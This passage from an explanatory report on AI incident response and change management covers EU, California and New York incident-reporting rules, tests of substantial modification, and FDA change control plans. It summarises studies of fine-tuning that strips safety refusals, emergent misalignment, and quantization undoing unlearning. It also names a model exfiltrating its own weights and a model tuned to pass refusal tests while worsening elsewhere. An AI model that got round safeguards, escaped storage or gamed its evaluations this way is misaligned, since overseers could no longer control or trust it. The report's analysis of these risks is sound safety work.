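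8. Inform those affected. Customers in safety-critical work should hear first, because they may need to switch to another system. The victims are often not customers at all. The hospital knows which patient received the wrong treatment, while the supplier knows which other hospitals run the same version, so each has people to contact. Commitment 9 of the EU Code covers reports to authorities and has no separate duty to notify victims. The plan has to assign that task.

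9. Feed the finding into the risk assessment. One incident can matter more than its harm suggests. If MITRE's robot misidentifies a patient in its first month, the failures that its designers assumed were independent may not be, and the argument for accepting the risk is then weak even if no patient suffered. Signatories of the EU Code have to take serious incidents into account when they assess a model's risks, and may have to widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

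Misuse complicates the order of these steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that security staff sometimes let an intruder continue so they can learn who the intruder is and how to keep them out. This can lead to a better fix, but it risks further harm in the meantime.

### Containment options and their costs

Developers who run a model on their own servers can restrict it in many ways without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues describe about twenty measures, which developers can combine. The main ones differ greatly in how much they affect customers.

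| Option | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Identifiable people misuse the system, or only trusted customers can safely keep access | Innocent users may lose access, and the developer may not know who uses the model through another company's app |
| Limit the number of requests | The harm depends on scale, as with mass disinformation | Heavy users find the service slow or useless |
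| Remove a tool or feature | The harm depends on one ability, such as browsing the web | Every task that needs the tool stops working |
| Restore an earlier version | A recent change caused the fault | Users lose later improvements, and the old version may have the same fault |
| Withdraw the system | The harm is severe and narrower measures do not stop it | Customers' applications break, and people who depend on them may come to harm |

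In one imaginary case, a developer raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists later discover that a political group has used them to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. It lifts the limit only several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards. It had to approve the exempt customers in advance because it would have had no time to vet them during an emergency.

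Withdrawing a system becomes harder the longer it has been in service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers depended on either by then. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once it runs inside many other products, especially if competitors keep operating.

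O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback before release, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and writing the right to restrict the service into customers' contracts. The hospital robot's fallback is for nurses to measure vital signs themselves. This works only while the hospital still employs enough nurses, so reviewers should check the fallback as well as the robot. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

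*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, repeats the main options and places them in a wider set of defences. It says developers also need thresholds for using these options, along with continuous logging and monitoring. SB 53 has since made part of this preparation compulsory. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not specify which containment measures they must have ready.

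### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of these measures require the developer to control the computers that run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot close accounts or tighten filters. Removing the file from a website stops new downloads only from that site, and people who already have a copy can share it or retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for such models.

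Published or leaked weights can also endanger models that remain under their developers' control. In another imaginary case, a leaked model helps attackers find prompts that defeat a second company's filters. The second company withdraws its model from everyone, including trusted customers, because attackers with such a capable tool could break into the trusted accounts. It later obtains the leaked model and uses it to train better defences.

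An assurance plan for an open-weight model cannot count withdrawal among its safeguards. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask hosting companies to stop serving the old one, but users may ignore all of this. Assessment before release therefore has to be stricter. Open weights do have an advantage for deployers. A hospital with its own copy can return to the exact version it tested, even if the supplier has retired it.

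### What Commitment 9 of the EU Code requires

The European Commission sets out the Code's rules on serious incidents in Commitment 9. Signatories must track, document and report at least nine things, as far as they know them:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the available material that shows how the model was involved
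6. what the signatory has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got round
9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

Only the last item mentions near misses. A signatory that has had many near misses but no serious incident has nothing to report under Commitment 9, although it must still consider them in its own monitoring.

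The first report covers items 1 to 7 and goes to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
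| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. A company with poor monitoring may learn this late, and therefore report late, without breaking the rule. The deadlines also allow for exceptional circumstances, which the Code does not define.

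While the incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends the final report, with all nine items, within 60 days of resolution. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolution, and its definition does not explicitly require evidence that the measures worked. A plan that relies on this definition should add a test of the correction before anyone closes the case.

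The preamble states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make companies more willing to report, but it does not protect them from lawsuits by victims.

### Three reporting laws compared

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, while the two American laws cover the developers of very large models. Only California's duty clearly binds anyone in December 2026.

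| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same kind of developer, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| What | Serious incidents with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
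| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| By when | Immediately once a link is established or likely, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
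| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| In force in December 2026? | Formally since August 2, 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No, from January 1, 2027 |

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Since Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, the natural reading is that nobody has to report under it before those dates. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their providers substantially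 modify them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Under the amendments, some reports now also go directly to the AI Office. It receives them when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include law enforcement and most products under EU safety law. It also receives reports about AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own incident rules. If MITRE's robot counted as a medical device in the EU, a wrong treatment would normally be reported under medical device law.

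Providers also lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on September 26 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, European Commission, 2025). The draft was based on the reporting duty beginning in August 2026.

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state had brought key definitions closer to California's. Both laws let members of the public report incidents. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the size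 threshold.

Under the RAISE Act, failure to report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* mentions only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of very large models have the same duty to report but do not face that penalty.

### Whether short deadlines produce poor reports

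New York's 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The case against short deadlines is that a developer may know little about the cause in the first few days, early guesses can mislead the regulator, and writing the report may occupy the people who should be containing the harm.

The EU Code requires different information at different times. Suppose a signatory learns that its model helped to disable part of a power grid, and resolves the incident 90 days later. It must submit a first report by day 2 and updates by about days 30, 58 and 86. The root cause analysis is not due until the final report, by day 150, unless it is ready sooner. If the company does not know part of the chain of events on day 2, it records the gap. The first report may therefore contain little detail, but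 the authority can already warn other operators or ask questions.

This design still takes up staff time when staff are busiest. It also depends on later reports being compulsory, and the laws are weaker than the Code on this point. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and requires a complete one afterwards, but sets no separate deadline for the complete one. In California, and in New York under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can stop after the first one.

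The first report is short in both states. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer can probably provide this in 72 hours, so the objection is weak against New York's deadline. But neither law requires a root cause analysis at any point. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements, so the state could improve this without new legislation.

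Outsiders will have trouble judging the quality of the American reports because both states exempt them from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries, but SB 53 requires it to anonymise and aggregate what it publishes. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

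## Which modifications need a new assessment?

Most corrections after an incident are modifications, and developers make many more to cut costs, improve speed or meet a customer's request. Repeating the whole assessment every time would take so long that developers would put off useful repairs, but if they repeat none of it, the assurance case will gradually stop matching the system. An assurance plan therefore needs a way to identify which changes require a new assessment, and the size of the edit is a poor guide.

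### Where a system can change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a released system into three layers.

| Layer | Typical changes | What assessors can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, quantization, or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) | Every task that relies on the model may change, including tasks nobody meant to touch |
| System | System prompt, filters, searchable documents, tools, routing, or the computing time allowed per answer | The weights and the model's name stay the same |
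| User-facing product | Differences between a chatbot and the API, or a switch to another model in mid-conversation | Tests run through the API may not describe the chatbot |

None of the seven providers they checked on this point disclosed which snapshot was running its chatbot. They also argue that current rules deal mainly with the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

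A similar list appears in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank paper that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It puts safeguards in a separate category and adds organisational changes, such as a new arrangement for human oversight. An assurance plan should cover these changes too, because dropping a human check removes a safeguard even if the software stays the same.

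### Why small edits can have large effects

The effect of a change depends on what the edited part controls. Suppose a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. Retraining the model on another year of similar applications may move most scores only slightly. Lowering the shortlist's cutoff score only requires editing one number in a settings menu, but it immediately changes who gets an interview.

Experiments on language models have found much larger effects from small amounts of training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had another model grade the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. This was a deliberate attack, but fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets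 also weakened the model's refusals, though less severely. A company that only wants a model to follow its house style could therefore damage a safeguard by accident.

Training can also cause damage far from its subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was much the same in both sets of examples, so an assessor who reviewed only the code would have had trouble predicting the result.

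Quantization involves no new training examples, and developers often treat it as a way to save money. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on models that had undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove particular knowledge. When the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. Quantization can therefore undo the safeguard in an assurance case that relies on unlearning to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

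Changes to prompts can matter as much. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators. In the most extreme case they found, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by 76 percentage points. This result concerns accuracy rather than safety.

All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't indicate how a current model would react. They do show that developers can't assume a cheap or brief modification is safe. A developer has to test a new model to find out whether it is less sensitive.

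### How change impact analysis works

Change impact analysis is a procedure for working out which parts of an assurance case a modification could make false. It starts with a description of the change and ends with a decision about how much to reassess. MITRE asks for this kind of analysis in its change management component, LA3, and a plan can divide it into five steps.

Deciding whether a modification needs a new assessment starts with a *description of the change*. Suppose the supplier of MITRE's hospital robot wants it to ask nurses less often to confirm a patient's identity. The engineers propose lowering the confidence score above which the robot proceeds without asking, from 0.98 to 0.90. The description includes both values, the reason for the change, the software version and anything else in the same release. Bundled changes need separate entries, because a reviewer may otherwise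 approve a risky change along with harmless ones.

The reviewer then *finds the claims and evidence that the change touches*. The change clearly affects the claim that the robot does not confuse patients, because the evidence for it comes from tests at the old setting and no longer describes the robot. The change may also affect an assumption in the safety argument. If the argument assumes that a misidentification requires several independent failures, including a nurse's mistaken confirmation, the new setting removes the nurse's check in some cases. The change probably does not affect how accurately the camera measures a pulse.

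The team then *chooses the tests*. It could replay stored patient encounters at both settings and count the extra mistakes, especially with patients who have similar names or faces. It could then watch nurses use the new version, since they may become less careful when the robot rarely asks for help. It should also repeat a few tests from areas it believes are unaffected. If one of those results changes, the team has missed a connection and has to widen its analysis.

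The *decision* can be to install the change, install it with restrictions, send part of the assurance case back to its reviewers, or start a new assessment. The plan should state in advance which results lead to which decision. Otherwise a team that has worked for months on an update will be tempted to interpret a mediocre result generously. In this example, the plan could require the team to keep the old setting if misidentifications rise beyond the accepted limit.

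Finally, the team *records the analysis*, including which claims it judged unaffected and why. Unaffected claims are easy to leave out because nothing seems to have happened to them. But after an incident, investigators will want to know whether the team misjudged the relevant claim or never considered it.

The procedure works best when a system consists of separate parts with known connections. A change to the robot's wheels gives little reason to doubt its patient-matching software. A large language model has no such separate parts, because the same weights produce its medical advice, code and refusals. A reviewer reading a description of Betley and colleagues' training data would not have listed "does not praise the enslavement of humans" among the affected claims. When a general-purpose model is changed, reviewers should therefore start with a broad set of quick tests, then use both the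 results and the description of the change to decide which claims to examine more closely.

### The EU's test of substantial modification

The EU AI Act writes a version of this decision into law for high-risk systems. Article 3(23), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Those requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

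Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page also gives an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment.

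CERRE applies the test to several imaginary changes. The first two have fairly clear answers.

| Change | Substantial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer extends a tool that screens outside applicants to internal promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds video analysis | Probably yes | The purpose, data and functions all go beyond what the provider assessed |
| A provider recalibrates a surgical risk score on more recent patients, under a plan it declared beforehand | Probably no | The provider foresaw the change |
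| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones | Unclear | The function is the same, but it affects more kinds of applicants |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear | Results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Unclear | The code and training data are the same, but the risks may differ |
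| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool | Unclear | It depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a replacement |

The four unclear cases are ordinary maintenance, so the test gives least help with the changes that providers make most often. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "affected". On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system may no longer meet a requirement. On a broad reading, any noticeable difference in accuracy or human oversight is enough, even if the system still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports a fairly broad reading, since it mentions changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. Ordinary product law suggests a narrower one. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's Blue Guide to product rules is whether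 there is a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk, but Article 3(23) does not mention an increase in risk.

Stable accuracy is not enough to decide whether a modified system needs a new assessment either. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy holds steady, but doctors notice that the explanations for different patients have become identical and therefore useless to families. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many doctors want a full reassessment.

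Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the set of requirements that define proper functioning, and the degree to which it meets them. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the set of requirements, so the modified system counts as a different one unless the provider planned for them. The doctors could therefore be right even though accuracy had not changed. But the criterion is so strict that, read literally, it would also treat an improved system as a different one. A provider can avoid that result by choosing a summary measure that hardly changes. Ferrario offers the criterion as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

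The Act also does not make clear who should reassess a combination of products when an update to one affects the others. In CERRE's example, software from other vendors uses the surgical score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to decide how readily a ward alarm should sound. After the score is recalibrated, the same score refers to a different patient population. The alarm may then perform worse, even though nobody changed it and no single product has undergone a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice because it knows how the products fit together. Its assurance plan can list which systems use one another's outputs and treat an update to one as a reason to test the rest.

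AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using outside tools, make changes harder to identify because they can alter their behaviour while running, for example as they accumulate memories. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write that one of the main difficulties for agent providers is distinguishing adaptation they anticipated from substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

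The company that makes the change may also acquire new legal duties. If a customer substantially modifies a high-risk system, the customer becomes the provider of the modified system. The same happens if a company turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool that filters job applicants, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered the model. CERRE finds it less clear what happens when personnel staff only use a general assistant to summarise applicants' CVs. Such an assistant has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging the change. The Act also does not appear to require a customer who modifies a system to notify the original provider.

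For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The same company therefore decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, whether the modified system passes. Authorities can check these decisions afterwards, which makes the written analysis more important.

CERRE points out that, under the Blue Guide, a new conformity assessment does not require a provider to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification does not affect. In practice, the provider therefore still needs a change impact analysis to decide how much work the new assessment involves.

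None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers also still have too little technical guidance. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the expected harmonised standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In June CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

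### One third of the original compute

The EU uses a different test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicative threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than one third of the compute (the total number of calculations) used to train the original.

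A company may not know how much compute the original developer used. For such cases, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists absolute figures, which are one third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

The threshold is high on purpose. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of developing their own, and a Commission spokesperson said that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A modifier that does cross the threshold has provider duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The same guidance treats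 further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the threshold never applies to that developer.

As a way to allocate legal duties, the guideline is reasonable. It would be unfair to make a small firm document the whole of a model that another company built. As a way to decide whether a model needs new safety tests, it would fail badly. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token. Suppose a company takes a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁵ operations, and fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

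6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

One third of the original compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly two million times as much. Yet training on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Removing a filter, rewriting the system prompt or connecting the model to a bank account requires no training.

The compute figure is only indicative, so a regulator could still find that a modification that used little compute caused a significant change. But a company that relies on the figure alone has little reason to look for such changes. An assurance plan should use the figure to check who is legally the provider, and a different criterion to decide what to test.

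### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. They designed the triggers mainly for models that customers use through an API.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability appears that was absent before | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider who counts as its provider |
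| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes a system prompt, filter, search system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or the computing time allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A provider could detect drift by converting the model's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the distribution before and after the change. It could also check how often the model still follows a required format. A model that starts writing longer answers might set off the drift trigger without becoming more dangerous, so the provider would correct the documentation but would not need to repeat every safety test.

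The proposal's main strength is that it matches the duty to the kind of change. Providers that edit system prompts every week could not feasibly run a full evaluation for each new prompt, but a log entry takes only minutes. The log would also help a customer whose application suddenly behaves differently.

The capability trigger is hard to apply because a provider has to run tests to find out whether it must run more. The proposal works only if some event triggers a first, smaller round of tests. That event could be a component change or any change to the weights. If nothing triggers the first round, a provider could remove a filter, disclose the removal on time and never measure the effect on refusals.

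Abraham and Bucknall do not set the system's numerical limits and have not tried it on real updates. They acknowledge that someone has to choose which behaviours matter. If a benchmark score rises by three points, for example, a regulator and a developer may well disagree about whether the change is significant.

### Compute, components or behaviour

A company can calculate how much compute a modification will use before training begins, and two auditors with the same records should agree on the number. But compute measures only the effort that goes into a modification, and one that uses little compute can still have a large effect.

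A list of components is nearly as easy to apply as a compute threshold, since a component such as the system prompt has either been edited or not. The list also covers changes made without training, which the threshold misses. However, it treats correcting a typo the same as removing a safety instruction. If every listed change led to a full assessment, staff would soon approve the assessments without reading them. Disclosure and a short set of tests are a better response to a listed change.

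Behavioural tests are the most direct way to check whether the system still acts as the assurance case claims. They apply equally to fine-tuning, quantization and prompts. However, they require the most resources and can find only the problems that testers look for. Before *Emergent Misalignment*, for example, few developers would have thought to ask a model trained on flawed code about its views on humanity.

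When a component changes or a model gets new weights, an assurance plan can call for a quick, broad set of behaviour tests and use the results to decide how much further to go. Some changes should lead to a deeper assessment whatever the quick tests find. For example, a new tool that lets a model spend money or a new group of users creates opportunities for harm that no earlier test covered. A change classed as "not substantial" may still need to be reported, as the stroke example from Ferrario and Hatherley illustrates.

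Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. It found little documented avoision of the Act so far and relies mostly on parallels from other industries. Chrysler, for example, designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were milder for trucks.

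When companies design modifications to avoid a new assessment, the harm depends on the threshold. Keeping training just below one third of the original compute doesn't make anyone safer, and a company may switch to a method that achieves the same effect with less compute. A company that redesigns an update so that refusals stay within a limit at least preserves the refusals that the tests measure, but it could also tune the model to pass those tests while the model's behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit that neither would end the problem.

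Providers could also use the definition of substantial modification to avoid a new assessment, because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw. CERRE observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition is legitimate if the provider tests the range of changes it describes, but it becomes a loophole if a vague sentence about "future model improvements" is enough to cover replacing the whole model. Providers might also avoid a new assessment by splitting a large change into several small ones.

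CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends excluding routine changes. CERRE's members include companies that would benefit from a narrower definition, but the concern is valid because safety repairs are also modifications and could be discouraged too. Limiting the new assessment to the claims affected by a modification reduces the burden on companies, and therefore their incentive to avoid assessment.

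The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market gives vendors a reason to avoid major design changes, even when those changes would fix a serious fault. Under the amended Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, the exemption ends once such systems undergo "significant changes in their designs", which recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor that sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design alone. If the vendor later discovers that the tool is biased against older applicants, replacing the model could make the tool subject to every high-risk requirement at once, while a smaller and less effective repair might not.

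## Can modifications be approved in advance?

A developer that knows roughly how it will change a system can ask for approval of those changes together with the system. The first approval then covers a stated range of later changes, and the developer can release each one without asking again if it passes tests agreed with the approver beforehand. If a change fails, the old version stays in service. Changes outside the range go through the ordinary approval process.

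Suppose the supplier of MITRE's hospital robot expects to retrain the patient-matching software every three months. The hospital could approve these updates in advance, as long as each new version, tested on a fixed set of recorded encounters, mistakes one patient for another no more often than the original does. The hospital would set this pass mark before anyone had spent months on an update, so nobody would yet have a reason to make it lenient.

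### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this method for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes such changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan as part of its decision on the device. The manufacturer can then update the device without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA published detailed guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The reissue is the current version.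 The guidance is not binding. Both versions divide a plan into three parts, which the 2024 text describes as follows.

In the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model to improve accuracy, or to let the device accept images from another brand of scanner. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

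The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, and precautions to keep the test data away from the developers. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

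In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a retrained model might work well with the old scanner, and the old model might work well with a new scanner, but the retrained model might fail with the new scanner.

The FDA gives several imaginary examples of where a plan stops applying.

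| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original | A claim that the device can now predict instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
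| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes a change listed in the plan but does not follow the agreed test, so the advance approval no longer covers the change. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan also usually requires a new application.

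The manufacturer still runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records. When it next applies for something outside the plan, the FDA expects a summary of the changes so far but does not intend to reassess whether each was adequate. The method therefore relies on strict criteria at the start and honest testing afterwards.

### One device, and how many have plans

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the program in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also considers the patient's age,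 sex and lung capacity, and it uses the first version if any of these is missing.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the program detects, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more patients. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on both measures, and the new version easily met that requirement.

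Ten points is a generous margin for a program that detects 41% of cases, because a loss that large would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients it now finds. The manufacturer based the margin on the statistical uncertainty in the first version's results, which was large because the test included few patients with the disease. The plan also required the new version to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. These targets limit the total loss even if the manufacturer makes many updates.

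Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because the cases are equally difficult. However, developers may gradually learn which cases the program gets wrong and adjust later versions to fit those cases. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, whose team includes IMVARIA staff, acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

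Most AI devices do not have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247 by mid-2025. Many of them predate the final guidance. The counts do not cover how broad the plans are or how often manufacturers use them. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. If manufacturers follow this advice, researchers could compare the plans.

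### The EU's shorter version

The EU AI Act allows a form of advance approval through an exception in Article 43(4) for systems that continue to learn in service. The exception covers changes that the provider determined at the first conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be, so a provider might write only that it will keep the model up to date. The FDA would see such a vague plan before authorising the device and could ask for more detail. In the EU, providers of recruitment tools and most other listed high-risk systems assess their own systems, so an outsider might not read the description until something has gone wrong.

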